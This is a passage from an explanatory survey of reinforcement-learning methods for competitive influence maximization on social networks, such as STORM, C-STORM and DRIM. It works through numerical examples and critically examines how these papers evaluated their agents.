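Suppose each tram campaign can now seed ten users, one per round, and sees its rival's earlier seeds before choosing again. One campaign could choose about 10³⁶ different sequences of seeds, before counting the rival's replies. A seeding heuristic avoids searching through them, but no heuristic is best in every setting. In Kempe and colleagues' network of physicists, for example, a rule that worked well under linear thresholds could do worse than random selection under independent cascades.

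The best heuristic can also change during a campaign. Once the opponents have seeded a hub, the supporters gain less from seeding a second hub with many of the same contacts and more from seeding a user who is between the opponents and an undecided group.

In *A Learning-based Framework to Handle Multi-round Multi-party Influence Maximization*, Lin, Lin and Chen (2015) therefore had an agent learn when to use each heuristic. Their framework, STORM ("strategy-oriented reinforcement learning"), was the first to apply reinforcement learning to competitive seeding over several rounds. Most later agents in this field copy its basic design.

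### How STORM works

In each round, STORM's agent picks one of four heuristics (degree, weight, blocking or local greedy), and that heuristic determines the seed user. The agent doesn't compare users itself. *A Learning-based Framework to Handle Multi-round Competitive Influence Maximization on Social Networks* (Lin, 2016) describes this as meta-learning, which here means learning which of several existing methods to apply.

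The agent's state is a short list of measurements of the graph that doesn't identify individual users. Two designs based on STORM, one by Ali and colleagues and one in Niknami and Wu's *MB-CIM*, both include the number of inactive users, the largest number of links that any of them has, and the total weight of the links leading onwards from inactive users next to a party's supporters. The agent can use these to judge how far the contest has gone, whether any hubs are left, and how much a party could win next.

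The reward depends on the party's total influence at the end of the game, so that the agent doesn't chase quick gains in each round. But maximizing a party's own total can call for different seeds than maximizing its lead over the rival. In the game with groups of 7 and 5, suppose the opponents have taken the larger hub. If the supporters want as many users as possible, they should take the smaller hub and win 5. If they want to win a vote, they should contest the larger hub, because a tie at 3.5 each is better than losing by 5 to 7. Niknami and Wu define each party's goal as its lead, but describe the reward as the number of users influenced.

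Lin distinguishes three situations according to what the agent knows about its rival:

- If the rival's strategy is known, the simulation can play it during training, and the agent learns a reply to it.
- If the strategy is unknown but the rival is available for practice, the agent can learn from repeated games how its own choices tend to turn out.
- If the strategy is unknown and the rival is unavailable, the agent has to prepare for an opponent it has never met.

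In the last situation, a party that cares about its lead can fall back on an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a minimum result, as in the blocking game.

### One round with numbers

Suppose four of the ten rounds are over and 2,600 of the town's 4,000 users are still inactive. The agent first converts its measurements into a code. Ali and colleagues scale each measurement to between 0 and 1, then code it as 3 if it is above 0.6, 2 if it is above 0.2 but no higher than 0.6, 1 if it is above 0 but no higher than 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The table applies this rule to four measurements.

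| Measurement | Scaled value | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users still inactive | 0.65 | 3 |
| Most links of any inactive user, relative to the biggest hub | 0.30 | 2 |
| Greatest outgoing weight of any inactive user, relative to the highest in the graph | 0.15 | 1 |
| Weight leading onwards from inactive users next to the opponents, as a share of all weight | 0.25 | 2 |

The state is therefore 3212. The agent looks up the row for this state in its Q-table, which holds an estimate for every heuristic in every state, here the number of supporters the campaign can expect at the end of the game. The descriptions of blocking and local greedy follow Zhang and colleagues, whose own agent uses versions of both.

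| Heuristic | Whom it selects | User | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | The inactive user with the most links | Nora | 900 |
| Weight | The inactive user whose outgoing links weigh most | Omar | 940 |
| Blocking | The contact of an opponent with the most undecided contacts | Pia | 1,010 |
| Local greedy | The user with the most others within two steps | Quinn | 980 |

Blocking has the highest estimate, so the campaign seeds Pia. The opponents seed someone too, both messages spread, and 2,350 users are left inactive. The first digit drops to 2, making the new state 2212. Suppose the best estimate in that row is 1,080. The game isn't over, so there is no reward yet, and without discounting, that estimate becomes the target for the old one. If the agent moves the old estimate a tenth of the way toward the target, its estimate for blocking in state 3212 rises from 1,010 to 1,017. After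 the final round, the target is the actual number of supporters.

During training, the agent also has to try heuristics that look worse. If a few unlucky games had pushed the estimate for blocking down to 800, an agent that always chose the heuristic with the highest estimate would never correct it. A common remedy is to pick a heuristic at random in a small share of rounds.

### What the menu saves and what it rules out

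This table has 256 states and 1,024 estimates. If the agent recorded whether each of the 4,000 users was inactive, a supporter or an opponent, it would need about 10¹⁹⁰⁸ states. The menu also cuts the number of ten-round plans from 10³⁶ to about a million. Once trained, the agent needs only a few measurements and one quick ranking of users per round. Unlike a fixed heuristic, it needs simulations, but only for training before the campaign begins.

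An agent that chooses from a menu of heuristics can also learn to pick the same one every time, such as "degree" or "blocking". With enough training, it should therefore do at least as well as the best single heuristic against the rival it trained against. A good test compares the agent with the best single heuristic on the same network, because only doing better than that heuristic shows that switching helped.

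However, the agent can never seed a user whom no heuristic selects. In the line of seven users from the previous section, for example, a leader should seed the middle user. Ranking by links leaves five users tied with two links each, and counting the users within two steps still leaves three tied. Blocking doesn't help because the rival hasn't seeded anyone. Whether the agent seeds the middle user therefore depends on how the program breaks ties, and training can't change that.

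The short code can also omit differences that matter. If the 2,600 inactive users form one dense cluster, a single good seed might reach most of them, but if they are spread over thirty small groups, the agent has to choose among the groups. Both situations could have the code 3212, and the agent would then treat them alike.

One remedy is to give the agent better heuristics to choose from. Niknami and Wu add one that finds the most reliable route from a candidate to each of the other users, multiplies the probabilities along each route, and adds up the results. For Ana in the five-user example, this gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 2.375 users. The true figure is higher, at 2.66, because Ana's message can also reach Dev by a second route. After each round, the program removes the active users and recalculates the scores, so a candidate's score drops if the users around it have already chosen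 a side.

They also add three measurements to the state: the greatest outgoing weight of any user, the ratio of the parties' budgets, and the weight of the users within reach. On a Facebook network of 4,039 users and 88,234 links, the agent scored between 49% and 55% with one of these, between 56% and 58% with two, and 65% with all three. On an artificial network of 100 users, the agent again scored highest with all three, at 68%. But it scored 53% there with the budget ratio alone, and adding the greatest outgoing weight lowered this to 48%. More information should help a fully trained agent, so the drop suggests incomplete training or chance.

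Niknami and Wu tested the full agent against rivals using fixed heuristics and against STORM, on the Facebook network and on two networks of physics papers and their authors. It outperformed every rival. The comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage, however, because they trained the model in 1,000 runs and reported the best result. If results from run to run follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 lies more than three standard deviations above the average. A thousand games is also few for this design, because eight measurements with four levels each would give 65,536 states, and a thousand games of ten rounds can visit at most 10,000 of them.

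### Scoring users directly

An agent does not need the menu if it learns to score every user. To do so, it needs an embedding for each user, which is a list of numbers that reflects the user's position in the graph. A program builds the embeddings in several passes, each time recalculating every user's numbers from those of their contacts.

For example, each of the seven users in the line can have one number, which starts at 1. In each pass, every user's number becomes the sum of their contacts' numbers.

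| Pass | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | User 6 | User 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

After one pass, each user's number is their count of links. After three, the middle user stands out because information about the ends of the line has reached them. Real embeddings use longer lists of numbers and replace the plain sum with a formula whose weights the agent learns in training. A Q-network then uses each user's list to estimate the value of seeding that user.

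*ToupleGDD*, by Chen, Yan and colleagues, uses this approach for a single campaign. It trains the agent on small, randomly generated graphs and tests it on different networks, where the agent's seeds spread the message almost as far as those chosen by the best conventional methods. The agent can be used on other networks because it applies the same learned formula to every user, regardless of the graph's size.

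An agent that scores users directly isn't limited by a menu, but it has to discover for itself that hubs are useful, and in each round it has thousands of options where a STORM agent has four. A rival makes learning harder, because each user's description has to include which side they and their contacts are on, and the value of a seed depends on what the rival does next. Chen and colleagues' agent has no rival, so the quality of its seeds doesn't show that direct scoring would beat a menu in a contest.

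### Deciding when to spend

STORM learns how to choose each seed, but an agent with a deadline must also decide when to use its budget. *A Novel Nested Q-Learning Method to Tackle Time-Constrained Competitive Influence Maximization* (2019) gives the example of companies that want to promote a product before Christmas Eve or a concert. An early seed has more time to win supporters. If every new supporter persuades two more people in the following round, a user seeded in the first of five rounds has brought in 31 people by the end, counting themselves, while one seeded in the fourth round has brought in only 3. Waiting can still be better if the later seed stops the rival from winning over a group of 40 people.

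In this method, one part of the agent learns when to select seeds, and the other learns how to select them. The two parts depend on each other because holding back a seed is worthwhile only if the agent will use it well later.

Niknami and Wu use a similar split for money. In one state in their example, spending one dollar has an estimated value of 0.7 and spending all the remaining money has 0.2, so the agent spends one dollar. It then uses a second table, whose state code has one more digit, apparently for the spending decision. In that table, choosing a new seed by its number of links has a value of 0.26 and competing for a user whom both parties want has 0.6, so the agent spends its dollar on competing. If both parties pay for the same user, each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total they spend on that user, so a party that spends $2 against $1 wins two times out of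 three.

Timing has also received little attention outside reinforcement learning. *Competitive influence maximization in voter dynamics* (Cai, Gerding and Brede, 2025) points out that most research on influence maximisation still assumes that a party allocates all its resources at the start, and so overlooks what the party could gain by spreading them over time.

### Moving to other and larger networks

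Early agents needed complete retraining after even a slight change to the network, which Ali (2021) describes as a weakness in *Learning-based Approaches to Tackle Competitive Influence Maximization on Social Networks*. To address this weakness, Ali, Wang and Chen used transfer learning in 2018, reusing what an agent learned on one task to speed up its training on another.

The coded states make it fairly easy to reuse estimates from one network in another. A town with 2,600 of 4,000 users inactive and a club with 65 of 100 members inactive both have a state code that starts with 3, so the same table fits both. The agent can train on the club, where a simulated game takes little time, and then use its estimates in the town, either as they are or as a starting point for more training. This works only if the same code calls for the same heuristic in both places. If the club is one tight group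 and the town consists of many loosely connected ones, the agent could choose the wrong heuristic in the town until further training corrects its estimates.

How the designer scales the measurements also matters. Ali and colleagues divide the largest number of links by the largest number possible, because their agent can't observe the whole graph and the real maximum isn't available. In a network of 60 users, a user with 40 links gets a 3. In the town, users with 40 links and users with 700 both get a 1. The agent therefore can't distinguish a minor hub from a major one in a large network, where the difference matters most.

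A table also becomes too large if the agent needs a more detailed view. Chung, Ali and Wang addressed this in 2019 with a deep Q-network and by using communities, which are groups of users with many links among themselves and few to outsiders. Later work calls their agent C-STORM. If an agent recorded four measurements for each of ten communities, with four levels per measurement, a table would need about 10²⁴ rows. A deep Q-network instead uses a neural network to calculate estimates from the measurements, so experience in one state also changes its estimates for similar states.

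Chung and colleagues also used quotas to divide the seeds among communities. Quotas keep the agent from placing all its seeds on hubs in a single cluster, which may have happened among the physicists when seeds were ranked by links. But quotas can also force the agent to seed a community that the rival has already won, so their benefit depends on how they are set.

Links also change during a campaign, as people make new contacts and drop old ones. NEDRL-CIM, which Ali, Wang and Chen presented in 2021, combines embeddings with deep reinforcement learning for networks that change over time. Embeddings suit these networks because a program can recalculate them whenever links change, without changing the learned formula. If users 4 and 5 in the line of seven lose contact, recalculating with three passes lowers user 4's number from 8 to 3, and users 2 and 3 now have the highest, with 5 each. The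 agent can respond to the new graph immediately, though its formula may work less well if the network becomes very different from those it trained on.

### Teams of agents

Until recently, one agent usually made all of a party's choices in these experiments. In *Polarity Related Influence Maximization through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kopacz and Chira (2026) give one party a team of agents. They use signed networks, in which links can be friendly or hostile. They first divide the users into communities with the Louvain method, a standard way of finding them, and then give some of the communities their own agent. Each agent picks a strategy for choosing a user from its community, and the chosen users together form the party's seeds.

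Dividing the work keeps each agent's task small. With five communities and four strategies, a single agent would have to compare 1,024 combinations, while each member of the team compares four. But the best choice in one community can depend on the choices elsewhere. Seeds in neighbouring communities may reach the same people, just as Ben adds less to the campaign once Ana is a seed. The agents therefore need to learn from their joint result, and it can be hard for an agent to tell whether a good result came from its own choice or a teammate's.

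Kopacz and Chira tested the team of agents on ratings between Bitcoin traders, votes on who should become a Wikipedia administrator, and friend-or-foe labels on the technology site Slashdot. They report that the agents could optimise the spread of positive influence on these networks. As in STORM, eleven years earlier, the agents choose strategies, which then determine the users. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built for the contest between a true and a false party also chooses from four heuristics.

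### Steering opinions continuously

For all these agents, a user who becomes a seed remains one. A campaign might instead keep messaging the same people and adjust how much effort it puts into each. In *Opinion shaping in social networks using reinforcement learning*, Borkar and Reiffers-Masson (2019) study a planner who does this without knowing who listens to whom.

Opinions in their model are numbers from 0 to 1. Some users are stubborn and never change. Others copy a randomly chosen contact, as in the voter model. The planner can also influence a few users directly. When one of these users updates, the planner determines their new opinion with probability α, and otherwise they copy a contact like everyone else. If the planner spends u on a user, its messages move that user to an opinion w(u). This function rises with u but has diminishing returns, and the planner's total spending can't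 exceed a fixed budget. In the long run, the average opinion of a user i whom the planner can influence satisfies

xᵢ = α w(uᵢ) + (1 − α) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that i consults contact j.

Suppose the planner can influence Sam, who otherwise listens only to Tess. Tess listens to Sam half the time and to a stubborn opponent with opinion 0 the other half. The paper's simulations use α = 0.6 and w(u) = u/(u + 0.1), so spending 0.1 on Sam gives w = 0.5. Sam's average opinion then settles at about 0.38 and Tess's at 0.19. Spending four times as much raises the averages only to 0.60 and 0.30. If the planner stops spending, both drift to the opponent's opinion, whereas a seed won in the earlier experiments is never lost.

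To divide its budget, the planner needs to estimate how much extra effort on Sam would change everyone's opinion, including Tess's. It learns this from who consults whom. Each time Tess consults Sam, the planner moves its estimate of the effect on Tess towards its estimate of the effect on Sam. Each time she consults the stubborn opponent, it moves the estimate towards zero. Since she consults each of them half the time, the estimate settles around half the effect on Sam, which is the correct value. Meanwhile, the planner shifts its budget towards the users on whom extra effort has the greatest total effect, and it must do this slowly so that the estimates have time to adjust.

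Borkar and Reiffers-Masson prove that this procedure converges to the best division of the budget. They chose it over Q-learning because Q-learning has no simple way to enforce a shared budget, where each unit spent on one user leaves one less for the others.

The experiments used three small networks: a karate club with 34 members, contacts among 75 people in a hospital, and a map of 45 connected areas in a macaque's brain. After 100 updates, the planner's result was within 1% of the optimum in at least three quarters of the runs on each network. A second version had access to the updates of only half the users outside the planner's control. It still came within 0.1% of the optimum on the karate club network in fewer than 3,000 updates.

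This planner knows less about the graph than STORM, which has access to every link, but it knows how strongly each person responds to its messages and can observe their conversations. A platform's owner might have this information, but an outside campaign usually doesn't. The stubborn users pull opinions away from the planner's goal but don't respond to its actions, so the proof doesn't cover a rival planner that is learning and shifting its own budget at the same time.

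## What happens when both rivals learn?

An agent that trains against a fixed rival has a stable problem to solve. If the opponents always seed the user with the most links, for example, the supporters can learn a counter-strategy that keeps working. But when both sides learn, each side's progress changes the problem for the other.

For example, suppose the false party in the blocking game with groups of 7 and 5 begins by always seeding the larger hub. The true party learns to guard that hub, the false party learns to switch to the smaller one, the true party follows, and the false party switches back. Neither agent settles on one hub, because both choose at random at the game's only equilibrium. At any point, an agent can do very well against the rival it has just trained with and then lose to that rival's next version.

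Learning agents can reach an equilibrium in some multi-round games. According to *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games* (2026), these include two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and games with a potential, the kind of function that Gentil and Bhaya used in their proof. Convergence is much harder to prove in other games. When the links between users keep changing at random, the paper gives only a weaker result about approximate equilibria.

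A seeding contest belongs to the first group only if both parties try to maximize their lead. Even then, the theorems cover only particular learning methods, not every pair of neural networks. Researchers therefore have to run the contest to see what happens. Zhang and colleagues did this with DRIM, a system in which the true party and the false party can both be learning agents.

### The contest

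Three papers describe DRIM. *Winning the Social Media Influence Battle* (Zhang, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used the email network of a Spanish university, which has 1,133 users and 5,452 links. A second 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues used the Facebook network of 4,039 users on which Niknami and Wu also tested their agent. *Beyond Binary Opinions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used both networks, added a third network of 22,470 Facebook pages and 171,002 links, and gave the agents new rules for exploration.

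A game has 50 rounds. In each round, the false party picks a seed and its message spreads, then the true party does the same. The false party goes first because corrections usually follow false claims. Seeds never change their opinions, so if both parties use their whole budgets on the email network, each can win at most 1,083 users.

Messages spread from a seed, contact by contact. In the simulation, every user has a probability of reading a message and a probability of sharing it, each set to 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. Users share only after reading, and an ordinary user passes on their own updated opinion instead of the original message.

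The agents observe two numbers: the number of links among "free" users, whose uncertainty is at least 0.5, and the largest number of links any free user has. The agents can't tell from these numbers who is winning. If 500 users have made up their minds, both numbers are the same whether those users chose the true party or the false one, so an agent can't learn to play differently when it is behind.

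As in STORM, the agent picks a heuristic, which then selects the user. DRIM's four heuristics are most links, blocking, local greedy and "active first", which selects the user with the highest product of reading and sharing probabilities. If all values are equally likely, one user in 16 has the top value for both, or about 71 people in the email network. Active first doesn't break these ties by number of contacts, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found that it behaves much like random selection.

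Both parties learn by PPO, but the reward changed between versions. In the 2024 version, it was the change in a party's number of supporters. In the 2025 version, each round a party receives the sum of its supporters' degrees of belief in its message. Before discounting, a supporter with a belief of 0.9 who joins in round 10 and stays adds 0.9 to the reward in each of 41 rounds, while a barely persuaded one with a belief of 0.04 adds very little. This favours early and firm conversions, although the published results still count supporters at the end. Both parties' rewards also rise as users become more certain, so one party's gain is no longer the other's loss.

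### How users weigh what they hear

DRIM's opinion model comes from subjective logic, a method of calculating with opinions based on incomplete evidence. Each opinion starts from three amounts of evidence: r for the true message, s against it, and W that supports neither. Dividing each by their total gives belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An ordinary user starts with (1, 1, 101), which gives 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. A false seed starts with (1, 100, 2), which gives 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02, and a true seed has the same numbers with belief and disbelief swapped. A user's prior leaning, which decides how their uncertainty counts, is normally neutral, at 0.5.

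When user i hears from user j, the model first multiplies j's belief and disbelief by a trust filter c between 0 and 1, and moves the remainder into uncertainty. It then combines the result with i's own opinion. The combination rule is easiest to follow as a ratio of disbelief d to uncertainty u:

new dᵢ/uᵢ = old dᵢ/uᵢ + c dⱼ / (1 − c(1 − uⱼ)).

The same rule applies to belief. Zhang and colleagues compare three opinion models, which use different filters:

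- The no-trust model has no filter, so c = 1 and users take every opinion at full strength.
- The homophily model sets c by how closely the two users' balance of belief and disbelief matches, so people mostly trust those who already agree with them.
- The uncertainty-based model sets c = (1 − uᵢ)(1 − uⱼ), which is high only when both users are fairly certain.

Suppose a neutral user hears from one false seed. Without a filter, the seed adds 0.97/0.02, or about 50, to the user's ratio of disbelief to uncertainty, which raises the user's disbelief from 0.01 to 0.97. Under the uncertainty-based filter, c is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, so the user's disbelief rises to only 0.03. The table continues the example with a message from a true seed.

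| Opinion model | Trust in the false seed | Disbelief after the false message | Trust in the true seed | Belief and disbelief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-trust | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Homophily | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.69 |
| Uncertainty-based | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 and 0.03 |

Under homophily, the party that messages a user first wins that user. If the false message comes first, it leaves the user so unlike the true seed that the correction has almost no effect. With no filter, two opposing direct messages cancel exactly, in either order. Under the uncertainty-based model, the user trusts the second message about twice as much as the first, because the first made the user a little more certain. The user ends up narrowly on the true party's side, with a support score of 0.51.

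This pattern continues if the parties keep taking turns. After three messages from each side, the user has a belief of 0.34 and a disbelief of 0.18. The formula is the same for both parties, so these numbers would be swapped if the true party had spoken first. At this stage, whoever speaks last has an advantage under the uncertainty-based model, and in DRIM the true party always speaks last.

The three models also differ in how far a message travels. Without a filter, the persuaded user passes the false opinion on at full strength, and a neutral contact also reaches a disbelief of 0.97. The false party's first seed can therefore convert a large part of the network before the true party has moved. Under homophily, the next contact reaches a disbelief of 0.50. Under the uncertainty-based filter, the next contact barely changes, because neither person is certain enough to trust the other, so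 early in the game seeds persuade mainly the people they reach directly.

### Are uncertain users more receptive?

Zhang and colleagues say the true party succeeds under the uncertainty-based model because users with high uncertainty are more receptive to new evidence. But in their formula, trust falls as the listener's uncertainty rises, which makes uncertain users less receptive. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had written that users tend to accept new evidence when their uncertainty is low, which matches the formula.

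However, trust doesn't fully determine how much a user's opinion changes, because a very certain user also has more evidence to outweigh. The next table shows how one message from a true seed affects users who have no belief in the true message. Their uncertainty varies, and the rest of their opinion is disbelief.

| Uncertainty before | Support score before | Support score after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
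| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The message has the largest effect on a user who has nearly settled on the false view, and the smallest on one who knows almost nothing. Real people seem unlikely to behave this way, although the slow start does protect a newcomer from a single false claim.

The uncertainty-based model also resets users whose uncertainty falls below 0.01 while their belief and disbelief are both substantial, turning most of that conflicting evidence back into uncertainty. For example, a user with belief 0.395, disbelief 0.600 and uncertainty 0.005 restarts with 0, 0.205 and 0.795. Their support score is unchanged, but new messages can now move them easily. In the first version, by contrast, users whose uncertainty becomes very low stop updating. The comparison of opinion models changes the filter and the reset together, so it can't show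 how much each contributes.

Earlier work on the same kind of model gives a more cautious account of uncertainty. *Is Uncertainty Always Bad?* (2018) found in simulations that uncertainty can help users avoid a wrong decision if they aren't already biased towards the false information, for instance if they have a neutral prior. *Mitigating Influence of Disinformation Propagation Using Uncertainty-Based Opinion Interactions* (Guo, Cho and Lu, 2022) used the same three filters in a game between attackers, ordinary users and a defender. Homophily produced the most polarisation, while uncertainty-based users could filter out people spreading disinformation. These findings are more consistent with resistance to early messages than with receptiveness to them.

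### Exploring when the agent is unsure

DRIM uses subjective logic to represent users' opinions and also to measure how sure an agent is about its next choice. The agent explores when it is unsure.

The policy gives each of the four heuristics a probability. The program treats these probabilities as an opinion and moves as much of it as possible into uncertainty. With four heuristics, the resulting uncertainty, called vacuity, is four times the smallest probability. If the probabilities are 0.24, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.27, vacuity is 0.96. The agent then has almost no reason to prefer the last heuristic, and it picks one of the four at random. It moves on to a second check only if vacuity is at most 0.01, which requires at least one heuristic to have a probability of 0.0025 or less.

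The second check measures conflict, called dissonance. Suppose the agent has nearly ruled out two heuristics but gives the other two probabilities of 0.500 and 0.498. Vacuity is only 0.004, but dissonance is about 0.99, well above the threshold of 0.6, so the agent explores again. If both measures are low, it uses the heuristic with the highest probability.

The usual alternative, entropy regularisation, rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. On the email network, with DRIM's full menu, replacing entropy regularisation with the two checks raised the true party's total against a learning rival from 691 users to 794. The change also helped against rivals that used blocking, local greedy or most links. Without "active first" on the menu, the true party still gained against a learning rival, but its total fell from 526 users to 440 against a rival that always seeded the user with the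 most links.

Low uncertainty doesn't mean the agent has found a good policy. Against a blocking rival, the STORM agent had a vacuity of 0.95, so it was choosing among its heuristics almost at random, yet it won 93% of the network. The DRIM agent with entropy regularisation had a vacuity of 0.02, but it had become confident in a worse policy and won 41%.

### Learner against learner

The main results in the 2025 paper come from games in which both parties learn and users follow the uncertainty-based model. To include STORM and its community-based successor, C-STORM, Zhang and colleagues adapted both to the same opinion model and rules. The table gives the true party's share of users. DRIM uses the two uncertainty checks, and the other methods use entropy regularisation.

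| Network | DRIM | C-STORM | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| University email | 70.1% | 48.7% | 37.4% |
| Facebook users | 70.3% | 44.8% | 28.2% |
| Facebook pages | 74.8% | 46.3% | 40.1% |

In their earlier Facebook experiments, Zhang and colleagues reported higher shares for all three: 86.0% for DRIM, 69.4% for C-STORM and 59.2% for STORM. DRIM also ran faster than the other two in every test. On the Facebook network in 2025, DRIM took about 11 seconds to choose a seed and spread its message, compared with 21 for C-STORM and 48 for STORM.

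The methods apparently never played each other, so these shares don't establish that DRIM beats the older agents. The 2025 paper describes both sides' agents as identical when both parties learn, so a DRIM true party faced a DRIM false party, and a C-STORM true party faced a C-STORM false party. The 70.1% is therefore the true party's share against another DRIM agent, which held about 30%. Either better play by the true party or worse play by the false party could produce this result.

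Changing the menu of heuristics shows how this can mislead. With entropy regularisation in both cases, adding "active first" raised the true party's total from 576 users to 691 when both parties were learning. Against fixed rivals, it lowered the total from 960 to 827 against local greedy and from 526 to 374 against most links. One possible explanation is that the false party's agent also received the new heuristic and did worse by using it. A false party that always used "active first" lost nearly all users to every method it faced.

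Without "active first" or the uncertainty checks, DRIM's true party won 50.9% of the email network, close to C-STORM's 48.7%. Most of DRIM's lead therefore comes from these two additions, which the researchers could also have made to C-STORM.

### Fixed rivals and the trouble with blocking

Games against fixed rivals allow a fairer comparison, because every method faces the same false party. The next table shows how many supporters the true party had on the email network. DRIM again includes the uncertainty checks.

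| False party's method | DRIM | C-STORM | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active first | 1,078 | 1,071 | 1,072 |
| Blocking | 647 | 1,083 | 1,059 |
| Local greedy | 961 | 524 | 461 |
| Most links | 582 | 229 | 64 |
| Learning agent | 794 | 551 | 424 |

DRIM did much better than the others against a false party that used the local greedy or most links strategy. Both are natural choices for a campaign that wants to reach many people, so these results are better evidence for DRIM than the games between learners.

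Against blocking, C-STORM won essentially every user it could, while DRIM won little more than half the network. Zhang and colleagues say that DRIM suits aggressive rivals better than defensive ones, and that a false party would rarely use blocking because it moves first. This may be true of real campaigns, but it doesn't explain why an agent that trained against a blocking rival failed to exploit it. Even without "active first", DRIM has essentially the same three heuristics as the adapted STORM, yet it won 530 users while STORM won 1,059. The available heuristics therefore can't explain the gap, so the cause must lie in the state, the reward or the training.

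On Facebook in 2024, DRIM also did worse than both older methods against a rival that used blocking and against one that chose heuristics at random. It still kept over 80% of users in those games.

### How much the opinion model decides

The choice of opinion model changed the results more than that of agent. The table shows the true party's supporters on the email network when its rival learned and when its rival always picked the user with the most links.

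| Opinion model | DRIM against a learner | C-STORM against a learner | DRIM against most links | C-STORM against most links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-based | 794 | 551 | 582 | 229 |
| Homophily | 5 | 533 | 4 | 5 |
| No-trust | 7 | 443 | 5 | 5 |

The same DRIM design went from winning 70% of the network to winning almost nobody. The earlier example with two seeds suggests why. Under homophily or with no filter, the false party's first messages can settle most people's opinions before a correction arrives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters, which is reasonable if people update in one of these ways. But they used only the uncertainty-based model for the rest of their experiments because, they say, the others leave little room for improvement. Their main results therefore depend on the one model that lets the true party recover.

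C-STORM reached 533 users under homophily, an apparent exception, probably because its learning rival wasted the first move. Against a false party using the "most links" strategy, which simply seeds the best-connected users, C-STORM also fell to 5.

A total of 5 is strange because the true party can place 50 seeds, and seeds never change sides. The game may have ended early because no eligible users remained, or the count may exclude seeds. In the first version of the experiment, the worst totals were close to 50, about what the seeds alone would add.

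That version also ranks the methods differently. When both parties learned under homophily, Zhang and colleagues reported 143 users for DRIM, 69 for STORM and 59 for C-STORM on the same email network. In the 2025 results, C-STORM came first and DRIM last. The change in the reward and other differences in the rules may have contributed. If each average comes from repeated games with one trained agent, it may also reflect how that agent's training went more than the method itself.

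Users' priors mattered less in the 2025 experiments. Raising the prior from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 0.47 to the true party's support score for a user with uncertainty 0.93, but only 0.03 for a user with uncertainty 0.05. Frequent messages made most users fairly certain by the end, so their priors had little effect on the score. STORM on the network of Facebook pages was an exception, and the authors suggest that its messages left many users uncertain.

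### Does moving first help?

The paper repeatedly describes the false party as having a first-mover advantage. This seems right under homophily, but in the uncertainty-based model the later message can have the advantage instead. The true party moves second and also last, because it answers the false party's fiftieth seed. Every experiment keeps this order, so none of them measures its effect. Letting the true party start in half of the games would measure it.

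The party that moves second also has more information. *Competitive Influence Maximization* (2019) points out that the second party knows all of its rival's seeds and can use a method designed for that situation, while the first party has to use methods designed for a single campaign. DRIM's true party can see where its rival has won support, but it can use this information only through the blocking heuristic. Its two-number state contains nothing about the rival's seeds.

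The true party may have had another advantage. In the first version, its seeds spread their message twice while false seeds spread theirs once, on the assumption that human judgement and public awareness help the truth spread. The main text of the 2025 paper repeats this rule, but the table of settings in its supplement gives each party one turn, and the section on comparisons says the numbers are equal. The 2024 Facebook paper has a similar conflict.

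This difference matters because all methods gained when the true party could spread its message a second time, though further repetitions added little. The 2025 comparisons probably used one turn each, which would help explain why DRIM's share on Facebook dropped from 86% to 70%. The 2025 paper also gives the discount factor as 0.99 in the text but 0.95 in the supplement. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to guess which settings produced the published numbers.

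### Did the agents reach an equilibrium?

Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether their agents reached an equilibrium, but their results suggest that the false party could have done better if it alone had changed its policy.

On the email network, DRIM won 582 users when the false party always seeded the user with the most links, and 794 when the false party learned. Yet "most links" was one of the heuristics that the learning agent could choose. If the true party's agent that trained against "most links" had found nearly the best reply to it, no other true-party agent could win many more than 582 users against that rule, including the one that won 794. The learning false party could then have gained about 200 users by switching to "most links" in every round.

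The false party also did better with "most links" than with a learning agent against C-STORM, STORM and every version of DRIM in the 2025 table. An agent with enough training should at least match the best heuristic it can choose. Its reward may explain part of the shortfall, because it was for total disbelief rather than the number of supporters. In the first version, where the reward did count supporters, DRIM's learning false party was slightly harder to beat than any of the fixed rules.

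The true party's results are less secure than they look, because a separate true-party agent was trained for each type of false party and then tested against that same type. The results show how well an agent can do when it knows what kind of rival to expect. A real defender might prepare for a campaign that seeds celebrities but meet one that seeds small groups. The papers include no cross-play, in which agents meet rivals they didn't train against, so they don't show how much performance would drop.

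A cross-play test would need little new setup. The researchers could play every trained true-party agent against every false-party agent, including those from C-STORM and STORM, and report each agent's worst result as well as its average. To look for an equilibrium, they could then freeze one party and train a new rival against it. If the new rival won many more users than the old one, the frozen party would have a weakness that did not show up in the original games.

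### When every user learns

Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) carried out a check of this kind in a different setting in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*. Every user in their model is a learning agent, and there are no rival campaigns or seeds. The researchers ask what happens when people want to be right but also want to agree with their contacts.

Each game has a hidden truth, either 0 or 1. Some users receive a noisy private hint about it. Over 20 steps, every user sees their contacts' latest guesses and then guesses 0, guesses 1 or waits. A correct guess earns 0.1, a wrong one loses 0.2, and waiting earns nothing. A user who guesses also gets an agreement score, averaged over all their contacts, that counts 0.1 for each contact who has made the same guess and −0.2 for each who has guessed differently or is waiting. The score for correctness has weight α, and the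 agreement score has weight 1 − α.

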